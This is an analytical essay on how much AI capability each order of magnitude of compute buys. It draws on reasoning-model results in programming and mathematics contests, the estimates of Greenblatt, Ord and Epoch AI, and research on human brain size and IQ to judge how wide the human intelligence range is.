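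The effects of RL training and longer reasoning are hard to separate. According to OpenAI's announcement of o1, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), RL taught the model to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones and try a different approach when one wasn't working. Those habits make longer reasoning worthwhile.

### Three models on Codeforces

Codeforces holds live programming contests online and rates participants on a scale similar to Elo. For *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), OpenAI simulated contests that had taken place after the models' training data ended. A model could submit ten solutions to each problem and got credit if any of them passed every test. Codeforces also rewards speed, which favours a system that can work on all the problems at once. For each problem that o3, the successor to o1, solved, OpenAI therefore gave it the median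 score of the people who had solved that problem with the same number of failed attempts.

The last column converts the percentiles to SDs, as in the previous section. GPT-4o is an ordinary language model that o1 was probably developed from, and o1-ioi is a version of o1 with extra RL on programming.

| System | Rating | Percentile | SDs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 808 | 11th | −1.23 |
| o1-preview | 1258 | 62nd | 0.31 |
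| o1 | 1673 | 89th | 1.23 |
| o1-ioi | 1807 | 93rd | 1.48 |
| o1-ioi, with a selection procedure | 2214 | 98th | 2.05 |
| o3, early version | 2724 | 99.8th | 2.88 |

Greenblatt describes o1-preview, o1 and o3 as about 1 SD apart, with roughly ten times more RL compute at each step. In the table, the steps are 0.9 and 1.65 SDs, an average of 1.3. He cites OpenAI for the tenfold increase from o1 to o3, but the one from o1-preview to o1 is his own guess. He says the results fit a constant gain in SDs better than a constant improvement in rank. The percentiles support this, since the first step improved the model's rank by a factor of 3.5 and the second by a factor of 55.

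The second step is probably too large. OpenAI had o3 write 1,162 solutions to each problem, then used a learned scoring function to rank them and decide which to submit. On one problem only 6 of the 1,162 were correct, so ten random picks would have included a correct one about 5% of the time, but a correct one was among those selected by the ranking. OpenAI mentions no such ranking for o1's rating of 1673. Comparing o3 with o1-ioi plus its selection procedure instead reduces the gap to 0.8 SDs. That gap is too small, because o1-ioi had already received additional training on programming.

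The normal curve also fits Codeforces ratings poorly. One SD corresponds to about 290 rating points between GPT-4o and o1-preview but 640 between o1 and o3, so the best participants are much further apart than they would be on a normal curve. OpenAI said o3 would rank among the top 200 active participants, which, combined with o3's percentile, implies a population of about 100,000. The best participant in a population that size would be at 4.3 SDs, well above o3. The strongest participants solved more than 85% of the problems in the contests they entered, and o3 didn't match them.

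### The same models on AIME

The AIME is a 15-question exam for the strongest high school mathematicians in the United States. On the 2024 exams, OpenAI measured averages of 9% for GPT-4o, 45% for o1-preview and 74% for o1 with one attempt at each problem. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised o1's score to 83%, and choosing among 1,000 answers with a learned scoring function raised it to 93%. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord puts o3's score at about 88%, which he read from a chart in OpenAI's launch video. That score is for a different version of the test.

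Greenblatt finds steps of about 1 SD here too, but OpenAI's figures aren't enough to check this properly. OpenAI's only comparison with people is that a score of 93% would place a student in the national top 500. In raw marks, o1 answered about 4.5 more questions than o1-preview, and o3 about 2 more than o1. Both steps can be 1 SD only if two questions near the top of the scale are worth as many SDs as four or five in the middle. That is plausible on an exam whose last questions are the hardest, but it's an assumption.

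### A tenfold increase in a small part of the bill

A reader of Greenblatt's essay objected that he had counted only RL compute. Pretraining, the stage before RL in which a model learns to predict text, used most of the compute in early reasoning models. Suppose that o3's RL took as much compute as its pretraining, and that each earlier model used a tenth as much RL compute as the next. RL compute would then be 10% of pretraining compute for o1 and 1% for o1-preview. Total training compute would then have grown by a factor of only 1.09 from o1-preview to o1, and 1.8 from o1 to o3. Dividing the Codeforces gains by those increases, expressed in OOMs, gives about 25 and 6 SDs per OOM.

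Greenblatt replied that ignoring pretraining probably makes his estimate only slightly too low. He thinks o1 had received far less RL than was ideal for programming contests, so most of the gain came from correcting that. He would expect a similar gain per OOM if OpenAI had increased pretraining and RL together in the best proportion. He wasn't sure of this, and noted an argument in the other direction, that the first increases in RL may have brought unusually easy gains, in which case later increases will bring less.

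His reply seems right about the figure of 25 SDs, which no developer could sustain. Tenfold increases in RL compute add little to total training compute only while RL is a small part of it. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, the next tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by 5.5, and the one after that by nearly ten. Ord points to a chart from xAI's launch of Grok 4 in July 2025, which suggests that the company's RL compute had already caught up with its pretraining compute.

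The factor of ten between o1-preview and o1 may also be wrong. Ord estimates from OpenAI's published training curve for o1 that a hundredfold increase in RL raised the AIME score from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from o1-preview's 45% to o1's 74% would take 1.8 OOMs of RL instead of one, and the gain on Codeforces would fall to about 0.5 SDs per OOM. If o1 also reasoned for longer than o1-preview, it needed less additional RL than that.

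### Ord's exchange rates

Ord's main source is a pair of charts in OpenAI's announcement of o1. They plot accuracy on AIME against the logarithm of compute, one for RL and the other for inference. OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes, but Ord judges that each axis covers almost exactly two orders of magnitude. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%. The RL line rose half as steeply, so the same improvement would need a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute.

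He found a similar slope in the chart from o3's launch, where four OOMs of RL raised the score from about 26% to 88%. The two RL charts agree well in terms of odds. The first implies that each OOM doubled the odds of a correct answer, and the second that each multiplied them by 2.1. An OOM of inference multiplied the odds by four.

Ord made another check using charts that compare successive models at different lengths of reasoning. If a tenfold increase in RL matches roughly a threefold increase in inference, o1 should match o3 by writing about three times as much. Ord finds that it does, and that o3 needs about three times as many tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write) to match GPT-5 on tests of software engineering and science. The second comparison is weaker support because he infers from this same pattern that GPT-5 had ten times o3's RL compute.

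Ord relies on other people's estimates for pretraining. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more pretraining compute, and he cites Jones and Epoch AI for the view that matching such a step takes about 1,000 times more inference compute. Since RL needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference, it would take a millionfold increase in RL compute. The millionfold figure is the least secure of the three. Jones found that in Hex, each tenfold increase in training compute matched about a 15-fold increase in search, so a hundredfold increase would match about a 225-fold increase, not 1,000-fold. At that rate, matching one GPT step would take about 50,000 times more RL compute.

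Ord expects RL to scale badly because the model learns so little from each operation. In pretraining it learns from every token of text, but in RL it may write thousands of tokens and learn only whether the final answer was right. He estimates that the model gets less than a ten-thousandth as much information per operation in RL as in pretraining.

Ord concludes that progress through compute is about to become much more expensive. He estimates that by October 2025 developers had increased RL compute about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training. Another millionfold increase would multiply that total by a million. For Grok 4, which xAI trained on 200,000 GPUs, this would mean replacing every GPU with five data centres the size of the one used to train it. Developers could still spend more on inference, but that cost recurs with every query, and Ord thinks longer reasoning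 gives a model more time rather than more intelligence.

These exchange rates are hard to reconcile with the Codeforces results. If 10 times more RL adds 1 SD, and 10 times more pretraining has the same effect as 1,000 times more RL, then 10 times more pretraining should add 3 SDs in programming contests, three times the gain on exams. This is partly because Ord compares models at the same length of reasoning, while the newer models on Codeforces may also have reasoned for longer, in which case the 1 SD includes some of the benefit of more inference.

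### How far the argument holds

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that RL improves performance largely by making longer reasoning productive, but disputes both the slope and the expected cost. The slope is estimated from a few points on charts without numbers, and those points come from early training runs, when RL was such a small expense that OpenAI had little reason to make it efficient. In one study that Epoch cites, a better RL algorithm improved scores at more than twice the rate of GRPO, a widely used alternative. The researchers used much less compute than OpenAI did for o1 and o3, so the comparison isn't direct. But doubling the slope on Ord's chart would make a tenfold increase in RL compute improve scores as much as a tenfold increase in inference compute.

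Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls very roughly five- to tenfold per year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve roughly 27% of the problems in FrontierMath. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same result, at about a third of the cost, even though each token cost more. Epoch warns, however, that small models trained to imitate larger ones may do better on benchmarks than in practice.

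This is a good answer to the claim that users will keep paying high prices for today's abilities, but a weaker one for takeoff, which depends on the cost of reaching abilities no model has yet. On that cost, Epoch largely agrees with Ord that harder tasks need more reasoning and are more expensive at first. Epoch also argues that RL makes some tasks possible that the earlier model couldn't have completed with any amount of inference, and this matters more for takeoff.

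OpenAI's results suggest that RL does more than lengthen answers. For the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students, o1-ioi generated 10,000 solutions to each part of each problem, and engineers designed an elaborate procedure for choosing which to submit. o1-ioi scored 213 points. OpenAI later had o3 generate about 1,000 solutions per problem and submitted the 50 on which it had reasoned longest. o3 scored 396, above the gold medal threshold of about 360. During training, o3 had learned to write a slow but simple program alongside a fast one and compare their outputs, a check that engineers had built into the procedure for o1-ioi. Each of o3's attempts may have been longer than o1-ioi's, so the number of attempts doesn't show which system used more compute.

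### What reasoning was worth in pretraining

In 2025 Epoch AI estimated how much more pretraining compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. Its researchers fitted an S-shaped curve relating the benchmark scores of OpenAI's GPT models to their pretraining compute, found the compute at which the curve reached o1's score, and divided it by GPT-4o's. On GPQA diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions at doctoral level, the estimate was about 9 times GPT-4o's compute. Across GPQA, a set of high school competition problems called MATH, and a mock version of AIME, the estimates lay between 1 and 100 times, with a central value of about 10.

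Reasoning thus helped about as much as one OOM of pretraining compute, although o1 had probably used less than 20% more training compute than GPT-4o. A comparison of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave similar figures. Epoch also compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answers with and without extended reasoning, and attributed roughly half of the gain (in OOMs) to reasoning training and half to longer reasoning.

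Ord attributes much more of the improvement to longer reasoning than Epoch does. In his own chart, the improvement at a fixed length of reasoning was small compared with the gain from reasoning about 30 times longer. Some of the disagreement may be over what counts as longer reasoning. Even with extended reasoning off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as much as its predecessor, and Epoch attributes the resulting improvement to training.

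Epoch calls its estimates highly uncertain. The curves have few data points, some test questions may have been in the training data, and nobody outside the companies knows which ordinary model each reasoning model came from. Pretraining methods also improved over the same period, which distorts the curve and could make reasoning look less valuable than it was. There is no single correct number for the gain, because it depends on how long the model reasons.

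The benefit of reasoning also varies widely between tasks. With its longest reasoning, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained four times as much equivalent compute on the mock AIME as on GPQA. About a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch examined showed essentially no improvement, and gains were slight on creative writing and on identifying where photographs were taken. Programming contests seem to be near the other extreme. On Codeforces, o1 was 2.5 SDs better than GPT-4o. If reasoning was worth one OOM of pretraining there too, the gain per OOM was more than twice that on exams.

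### Past the best contestants

By 2026 AI systems had matched or beaten the best human contestants in several contests. The table shows the leading results in each year. AtCoder, a Japanese contest organiser, invites the world's best programmers to an annual final with two divisions.

| Contest | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI (programming, school students) | OpenAI, 49th percentile | OpenAI, 98th percentile | Nemotron, above the best contestant |
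| ICPC World Finals (programming, university teams) | – | OpenAI, all 12 problems solved | – |
| AtCoder, open-ended problems | – | OpenAI, second | OpenAI, first |
| AtCoder, problems with exact solutions | – | – | OpenAI, first |
| International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) | Google, silver level | Google DeepMind and OpenAI, gold level | Huawei and Xiaohongshu, perfect scores claimed |

OpenAI's system would have placed first at the 2025 ICPC, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026). That system was a group of general reasoning models that OpenAI hadn't trained specially for the contest. At AtCoder's 2026 final, OpenAI's system solved all five exact problems and scored 8,300 points, against 4,300 for the best human. It took about three hours to solve one of the two hardest problems. Borys Minaiev, an OpenAI researcher,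 said the system combined a model comparable to GPT-5.6 with a small program that increased the compute used on each problem. He said it couldn't have solved most of the problems six months earlier.

OpenAI also won the open-ended division, where contestants look for the best solution they can find. Przemysław Dębiak, who had narrowly beaten OpenAI's model in that division in 2025, guessed that people would need at least a few more days to match the winning score (Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026)).

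The clearest measurement of the gains from training and from extra inference comes from the IOI. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) reports that a small version of the Nemotron language model scored 130 points on the 2025 problems. Fine-tuning on worked solutions, followed by RL, added 161 points, bringing the score to 291. Using extra inference to repeatedly generate, test and refine solutions added another 177, bringing it to 468, above the gold threshold of 438. A larger model in a system built for the contest then attempted the 2026 problems during the olympiad, under the contestants' limits on time, internet access and submissions. It scored 535 out of 600, while the best contestant scored 498.

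The evidence for perfect scores in mathematics is weaker. Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 out of 42 at the 2025 IMO, according to Chen's *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (2026). In July 2026, two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu (also known as RedNote), announced scores of 42. The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026) reports these scores as the companies' claims. The companies received the problems only after the students had finished and had to submit their answers within a time limit. Xiaohongshu said that the IMO's organisers had graded its solutions and that the rules prohibited human help.

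The same article describes an informal test by the investor Deedy Das, who said on LinkedIn that four other systems, including models from OpenAI and Anthropic, had also scored 42. His test makes such scores more plausible but doesn't confirm the companies' results.

A perfect score of 42 ties the best human result. Seven of the 666 students also achieved it, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *نموذجا ذكاء اصطناعي صينيان يحلّان مسائل أولمبياد الرياضيات بلا خطأ* (2026). That is about the top 1%, so a perfect score places a system at least 2.3 standard deviations above the average contestant.

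### From the median contestant to the best

At the IOI, AI went from about the median contestant to above the best in about two years. OpenAI's system was at the 49th percentile in 2024, and Nemotron did better than the top contestant in 2026. Most of the improvement came in the first year, when OpenAI's systems gained 2.1 SDs relative to other contestants. On Codeforces, o1-preview was somewhat above the median participant in September 2024, and a year later OpenAI's system solved every problem at the ICPC. This one-year estimate is less reliable than the two-year one because it compares results from two contests with different participants and rules.

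In mathematics, the record starts with Google's silver-level result in 2024. That was already well above the median contestant, since about a quarter of contestants at the 2026 IMO won silver or gold. If the companies' claims are correct, AI systems went from there to a perfect score in two years.

These times aren't enough to calculate the gain per OOM. At Greenblatt's general figure of 1.2 OOMs of effective compute a year, OpenAI's progress at the IOI between 2024 and 2025 would be 1.7 SDs per OOM. But RL compute was growing much faster than that, and OpenAI had changed both the training and the procedure for using the model. In 2024 it entered a version of o1 built for the contest, and in 2025 it entered general reasoning models.

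Even more things changed between the mathematics results. Google's 2024 system took two to three days to solve four problems, so the later systems didn't improve simply by taking longer. They may still have used more compute by running many attempts in parallel. Asharq Al-Awsat notes that Huawei and Xiaohongshu hadn't published enough about their models' size, computing resources or number of attempts to allow an independent comparison.

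## Human brains: size, intelligence and the width of the human range

Human brains provide a different kind of evidence about compute and skill, because psychologists can compare brain size with intelligence test scores. They are also central to the debate over how wide the range of human intelligence is. If a genius's brain is almost the same as an average person's, an AI that has reached the average might need only slight changes to surpass the genius.

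### The case for a narrow range

Yudkowsky's *My Childhood Role Model* contrasts two drawings of the scale of intelligence. The everyday scale runs from the village idiot to Einstein. On the scale Yudkowsky thinks matters for AI, a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein are all near the left end, and the line continues far to the right. He places Einstein and the village idiot close together because both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and any genetic differences between them are minor "engine tweaks" compared with what separates either of them from a chimpanzee.

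He also argues that even Einstein was far from any upper limit on intelligence. Evolution shaped the brain for hunting and arguing over shares of the meat. Even with trillions of synapses, a person needs full concentration to multiply two three-digit numbers in their head.

Bostrom made the same case in a 2015 TED talk, excerpted by CSER, a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk. He expects AI to need many years of hard work to reach the level of a mouse, many more to reach that of a chimpanzee and more again to reach that of the village idiot. He expects it to pass the physicist Ed Witten moments later, saying "the train doesn't stop at humanville station". He writes in *Superintelligence*, as quoted by organism.earth, that a dumb person and a clever person have "nearly indistinguishable minds".

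At a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter disagreed with Yudkowsky's drawing and told him that Einstein belonged far off to the right.

The anatomical similarity is hard to dispute. But the argument needs a second premise, that because of this similarity, an engineer who has built a mediocre mind is close to building a brilliant one.

### The case for a wide range

Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, disputes that premise with an analogy. In a yard full of rocket cars that look alike, some do hundreds of miles per hour and others barely crawl. A slow car may just have a broken fuel tank and otherwise contain nearly all the design work of a fast one. An inventor's car that is slightly slower than the slowest of them doesn't contain that work, so being close to the slowest doesn't mean the inventor will soon catch up with the fastest.

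People may differ in the same way. Harmful mutations appear in every generation, and natural selection removes them only gradually. If many of them affect the brain, people will vary in intelligence however hard it is to design a better brain, so the variation is weak evidence of how much work an AI developer has left. Grace's extreme example is a dead brain, which closely resembles a living one. AI surpassed the abilities of a dead human long ago, but this was no evidence that it would soon surpass those of a living one.

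A reader replied that computers might quickly become better versions of a design they already have. Grace answered that the leading AI system is by definition the best anyone has built, so it would be strange if developers had a good design and only broken copies of it. The reasoning models of 2024 are a partial counterexample, since o1 seems to have gained about as much as it would have from ten times more pretraining, for little extra training compute. That gain came from something closer to repairing an existing design than to creating a new one.

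Grace's objection shows only that similar brains don't imply a narrow range of intelligence. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* cites differences in performance as evidence that the range is wide. William Shockley found in 1957 that the most productive researchers in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive. In one year of the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. People's bodies, like their brains, have nearly identical designs, yet the fastest people run a mile about four times as fast as mediocre runners. AI Impacts cautions that learning and other skills may explain much of the difference in cognitive work, and that tenfold gaps may not be common.

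The history of AI is more direct evidence. Chess programs took decades to go from beginner to champion, and Grace expects general AI to progress gradually too. If general AI consists of many narrow skills, each crossing the human range slowly and at a different time, combining them wouldn't make the overall crossing much faster. She acknowledges that general AI might differ from board games, for instance if it depends more on better algorithms or more training data than on hardware.

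### Which scale makes the range wide?

Scott Alexander, who writes Slate Star Codex, found the narrow-range argument convincing until he saw Grace's data, then tried to reconcile the two. One explanation he considered is that human brains didn't evolve to play chess, so most people use them inefficiently for it. He compares this to a child whose powerful computer is locked so that it runs only Minecraft. The child can build a calculator out of Minecraft blocks, but it will manage only a few operations a second. A bad chess player may be using the brain about as inefficiently, while a master has learned to use more of its capacity. The human range would then be wide in chess but narrow in tasks the brain evolved for. Alexander doubts this explanation because driving uses abilities the brain evolved to have, yet as of 2017 self-driving cars had also spent a long time between the worst and best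 human drivers.

He also considers whether the human range is huge, even compared with the gap between people and other animals. The encephalisation quotient, which compares an animal's brain size with the size predicted from its body, is about 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimpanzees and 7.5 for humans. The step from chimpanzee to human is larger than the step from mouse to chimpanzee in absolute terms (5 units against 2), but smaller as a ratio (a factor of 3 against a factor of 5).

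The choice of scale matters for brain volume too. In a sample of 46 men that Alexander cites, volumes ran from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, while chimpanzees have 275 to 500. The men's range is 450 cubic centimetres, not much less than the gap of 550 between the smallest of their brains and the largest chimpanzee brain. On a logarithmic scale, the men's range is less than half that gap, at 0.15 orders of magnitude against 0.32.

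Much of the disagreement therefore comes from measuring different things. Yudkowsky and Bostrom compare brain designs, while Grace and AI Impacts compare performance, and people whose brains are similar in design can differ greatly in what they achieve. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) adds that such forecasts sometimes assume all intelligences can be ranked on a single scale. For takeoff, the relevant width of the human range is the number of OOMs of compute between an average performer and the best. Brain size offers a way to estimate it.

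### Six SDs from a tenfold larger brain

In a footnote to his essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt starts from two figures. One SD of brain volume is about 12%, and people whose brains are 1 SD larger have IQs about 0.3 SDs higher on average. A tenfold increase in volume is about 20 steps of 12%, because 1.12 multiplied by itself 20 times is close to ten. If each step adds 0.3 SDs of IQ, then

SD of IQ per OOM = 0.3 × log(10) / log(1.12) = 0.3 × 20.3 ≈ 6

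That is about six times the figure for language models from the exams. The calculation assumes that training compute is proportional to brain volume, and Greenblatt considers several ways it might not be.

| Assumption | SD of IQ per OOM of compute |
|---|---|
| Compute rises in proportion to volume | 6 |
| Synapses rise with volume to the power 1.5 | 4 (Greenblatt has 5) |
| Synapses rise with the square of volume | 3 |
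| Training data rises in proportion to volume | 3 |
| Correction for compute per use | 4–5 |

The adjustments for synapses assume that each neuron in a larger brain has more neurons to connect to. Chimpanzees do seem to have fewer synapses per neuron in the neocortex than people. If synapses rise with volume to the power 1.5, a brain 12% larger has about 19% more synapses, and a tenfold increase in compute equals 13 such steps instead of 20. Thirteen steps of 0.3 SDs make about 4 SDs, so Greenblatt's figure of 5 appears to be a mistake.

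The adjustment for data is made because developers usually increase a language model's size and training text together, so a model ten times larger takes about a hundred times the compute. If a tenfold larger brain is equivalent to such a model, it represents two OOMs, and the gain per OOM halves. But a person with a larger brain doesn't live through more experience, so the gain in IQ came from size alone. Greenblatt acknowledges that 6 might be too low for this reason, since a developer can increase data as well. This conflicts with the argument for halving, which seems less persuasive.

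The last row adjusts for inference, the compute used in thinking. A brain ten times larger uses ten times as much compute at every moment, whereas a developer with ten times the training compute would normally build a model only about three times larger. Some of the larger brain's advantage therefore comes from inference. Greenblatt chose the figure of 4 to 5 by judgement, without calculating it.

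The adjustments for synapses and data compound. With the power of 1.5 and data growing alongside synapses, the gain falls to about 2 SDs per OOM, the bottom of the range of 2 to 6 in Greenblatt's main text. He puts little weight on the brain comparison, but it raises his overall estimate somewhat.

### Brains against chess programs

Grace made a similar calculation in chess ratings. She took one SD of brain size as 10% and the correlation between brain size and intelligence as one third. Doubling a brain then adds about 7 SDs of size, which she equates with roughly 2 SDs of intelligence. She converts this to 300 Elo points using an estimate from Levitt's *Genius in Chess* that she calls unjustified. The estimate fits her own figure of 300 points per SD of chess skill if each SD of intelligence adds half an SD of chess skill.

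By her count, doubling the hardware gave chess programs only 30 to 60 points, so doubling brain size appeared to gain five to ten times as much. With Greenblatt's 12% and a correlation of 0.24, which the largest review supports, a doubling of brain size is worth about 220 points, so the gap is smaller but still large.

The gap may reflect different kinds of compute more than a difference between brains and machines. Stockfish 8 also gained about 225 points per doubling when it searched very few positions, and much less once it was already strong. A larger brain is also more like a larger neural network than a longer search. In Go, the guess is that doubling the size of the network is worth one handicap stone, or around 200 points. Neither similarity is strong evidence, since Grace's conversion from IQ to chess could easily be off by a factor of two.

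### How strong is the correlation?

The number of SDs per OOM is proportional to the correlation between brain volume and IQ, and estimates of that correlation have fallen. The first study to use brain scans found 0.51. *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations* (Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues, 2022), the largest review, combined 194 independent samples totalling more than 26,000 people and found 0.24.

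The researchers also repeated the analysis under many reasonable choices of which studies to include and how to combine them. The resulting correlations ranged from 0.10 to 0.37, but most were in the mid-0.20s and three quarters were 0.26 or lower. Early studies reported larger effects than later ones, and selective publication seems to have inflated the average a little. But Gignac and Bates reanalysed a smaller set of studies and concluded that the correlation would be about 0.40 with tests that measure general intelligence well. Pietschnig and colleagues also found stronger correlations with such tests.

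The table applies these correlations to Greenblatt's calculation. The last column represents either of the adjustments that halve the result.

| Correlation | SD of IQ per OOM, unadjusted | Synapses to the power 1.5 | Halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 0.24 | 4.9 | 3.3 | 2.4 |
| 0.30 | 6.1 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| 0.40 | 8.1 | 5.4 | 4.1 |

At 0.24, the best-supported value, Greenblatt's range of 3 to 6 becomes roughly 2.5 to 5.

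### Does a larger brain cause higher intelligence?

A correlation between brain size and IQ can't be used to estimate how much size affects intelligence if something else, such as childhood nutrition, separately increases both. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) raises this problem and notes that there is little solid data on how extra neurons would affect a person whose brain was otherwise unchanged.

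Comparing siblings removes many such causes, because siblings share a home and parents. *The causal influence of brain size on human intelligence* (Lee, McGue and colleagues, 2019) found that the sibling with the larger brain tended to score higher, though it notes that earlier studies with fewer than 100 people had found no such tendency. Lee and Morris (2025) report that the 2019 result was highly significant for both brain volume and head circumference, and they think the link is probably causal.

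Genetic studies support that conclusion. If larger brains raise intelligence, a gene variant that enlarges the brain should also raise IQ. But a variant can raise IQ without enlarging the brain, for instance by improving connections between neurons. Lee and Morris describe results that fit this pattern. At all 24 of the sites in the genome most strongly linked to brain volume, the variant that enlarged the brain also raised IQ. At the 243 sites most strongly linked to IQ, the variant that raised IQ also enlarged the brain in only 62% of cases, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

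The result of 24 out of 24 weakened when larger studies added more sites. Lee and Morris suspect that volume is a proxy for the real cause, possibly the number of neurons in certain regions. *Genome-wide meta-analysis of brain volume identifies genomic loci and genes*, which supplied the 24 sites, reports a genetic correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and intelligence, close to the ordinary correlation in Pietschnig's review. *Mendelian randomization suggests that head circumference, but not birth weight and length* also finds that people whose genes give them larger heads in infancy score higher on intelligence tests, but it finds no such effect for genes that affect size at birth.

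Causation in this sense still doesn't isolate the effect of size, which is what Greenblatt needs. He notes that people with fewer harmful mutations may have both larger brains and better-working ones, and that ageing shrinks the brain while harming it in other ways. A gene that adds neurons may also improve them. Such effects would make 6 SDs an overestimate of what size alone can do.

### From 12% to tenfold

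Nearly everyone's brain volume lies within 3 standard deviations of the average, and the largest brains in that range are about twice the size of the smallest. A tenfold increase is more than three times as wide on a logarithmic scale, and is larger than any difference in brain size that psychologists have measured.

Greenblatt assumes that IQ rises with the logarithm of brain size. If it rose by the same amount for each extra cubic centimetre instead, a tenfold increase in brain size would be 75 SDs of volume. With a correlation of 0.24, that would raise IQ by 18 SDs, compared with 4.9 under the logarithmic assumption. The two curves nearly coincide over a factor of two in brain size, so it is hard to tell from human data which fits better. The gains could also level off not far above the size of the largest human brains.

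Other species span a wider range of brain sizes than humans do, but they are a worse comparison. A chimpanzee's brain has about a quarter of the volume of a human one. On the logarithmic curve, again with a correlation of 0.24, shrinking a human brain that much would lower IQ by 2.9 SDs, to about 56. People with that IQ can hold a conversation and chimpanzees can't, so something besides volume must separate the species. Yudkowsky thinks it is mostly better algorithms in the brain. In *New report*, he takes the growth of our ancestors' brains as a sign that better wiring had made extra size more worthwhile, not as a measure of the effect of size alone. In *Meta-analysis of associations between human brain volume and intelligence differences*, Pietschnig, Penke and colleagues (2015) likewise warn against treating brain size as a direct stand-in for differences in intelligence.

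The same figures help to reconcile the narrow and wide views. People 4 SDs above average in IQ have brains that are, on average, only about 11% larger than normal, or a twentieth of an OOM, so the hardware gap is as small as Yudkowsky and Bostrom say. But volume accounts for only about 6% of the variation in IQ. Gaining those 4 SDs through volume alone would take a brain about 6.6 times larger, so the human range is much wider when measured by the extra tissue needed to reproduce it.

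### What an IQ above 145 could mean

IQ scores come from ranks. Test makers give a test to a sample of people, put the results in order and assign scores that follow a normal curve. An IQ of 145 is three standard deviations above average, which about one person in 740 reaches. A sample of 2,000 people would contain about three of them, too few to say reliably how someone at 150 differs from someone at 160.

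With 8 billion people alive, the top-ranked person would have an IQ of about 195. A higher IQ can only be a rank in a larger, imaginary population. An IQ of 300 would mean the best of about 10^40 people, and we can't infer anything from that rank about what such a person could do.

Item response theory, the method behind Epoch AI's index, can also be used to extend the scale. On a typical IQ question, the chance of a correct answer follows an S-shaped curve, rising from 10% to 90% over about 50 IQ points, though this width varies from about 25 points to over 70. Scores on this scale agree closely with rank-based scores between about 70 and 145. If the curve keeps its shape, a 100-point lead raises the chance of solving a problem from 1% to more than 98%.

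An IQ of 200 would then have a testable meaning, provided somebody could find problems of the right difficulty. An IQ of 1000 would describe the most capable of ten minds, spaced 100 points apart starting at 100, where each reliably solves problems that the one below it can't. It wouldn't mean ten times as intelligent as average, because the scale has no natural zero. Nobody can test the higher scores until minds that capable exist.

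The physicist Stephen Hsu calculated that genetic engineering, taken to its limit, could produce people a hundred SDs above average. Alexander gives this as an IQ of about 1,000, but at 15 points per SD it would be 1,600. He says the idea sounds absurd, but if evolution did something comparable to our ape ancestors, the human range could be enormous. AI would then take longer to cross that range. A change that large would also suggest that intelligence is easy to increase once the basic design works, just as a bigger hydrogen bomb needs only more hydrogen.

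### Fifty IQ points per OOM

A 2026 argument, also based on item response theory, links IQ to compute without using brain size. On a typical AI benchmark, the success rate follows an S-shaped curve against the logarithm of effective training compute. It rises from 10% to 90% over half an OOM to two OOMs, or about one on average. On an IQ question, the same rise in the chance of a correct answer takes about 50 IQ points. If the two ranges are treated as equivalent, one OOM is worth about 50 points, or 3.3 SDs, with a plausible range of 25 to 100 points.

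By this conversion, the 90 IQ points from 3 SDs below average to 3 above correspond to 1.8 OOMs of effective compute. Human brains don't differ nearly that much in size or energy use. The difference would have to come from more efficient wiring, better learning, or the share of neurons available for abstract thought, since most of the brain handles tasks such as vision and movement.

One objection is that benchmark curves look this way by design. Developers don't publish tests that models already pass, and they mix easy and hard questions so that a test stays useful for longer. New benchmarks might therefore show similar curves no matter how fast AI was improving. The usual reply is that the curves are symmetrical and about equally wide only on a logarithmic scale. This supports using the logarithm, but it doesn't support the figure of 50 points. That figure depends on the width of the curves,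 which designers can increase by including a greater variety of questions. The argument also relies on comparing whole benchmarks with single IQ questions, whose curves should be narrower. Correcting for that would raise the number of points per OOM.

Epoch AI's index suggests a correction in the other direction. Its slopes imply that going from 10% to 90% takes a gain of 21 index points on ARC-AGI and 55 on WeirdML. At 9 index points per OOM of training compute, these widths are 2.3 and 6.1 OOMs, well above the assumed average of one. Spreading 50 IQ points over them would give 22 or 8 points per OOM, or about 1.4 or 0.5 SDs. Two benchmarks aren't a representative sample, but using them brings the method's result close to the one from exams.

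TrackingAI's tests also show a slower rise than 50 IQ points per tenfold increase in compute would imply: 15 to 20 points a year, rather than 50 or more. The models' uneven skills could hide part of the rise, as they do on other exams, but no measurement shows that they hide enough to explain the gap.

At 50 IQ points per OOM, going from IQ 100 to 1000 would take 18 OOMs more effective compute and roughly 9 OOMs more training data. Ordinary chips can become only about 5 OOMs more efficient before they reach the Landauer limit, the minimum heat a computer must release to erase a bit. If better algorithms supply another 5, which is a guess, the remaining 8 have to come from more hardware and power. Data centres already use around 1% of the world's electricity, so even 2 OOMs more would require a much larger economy. Capturing the Sun's entire output might allow 25 OOMs more computation than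 today's AI chips perform, which would put the ceiling for the solar system somewhere around IQ 2000.

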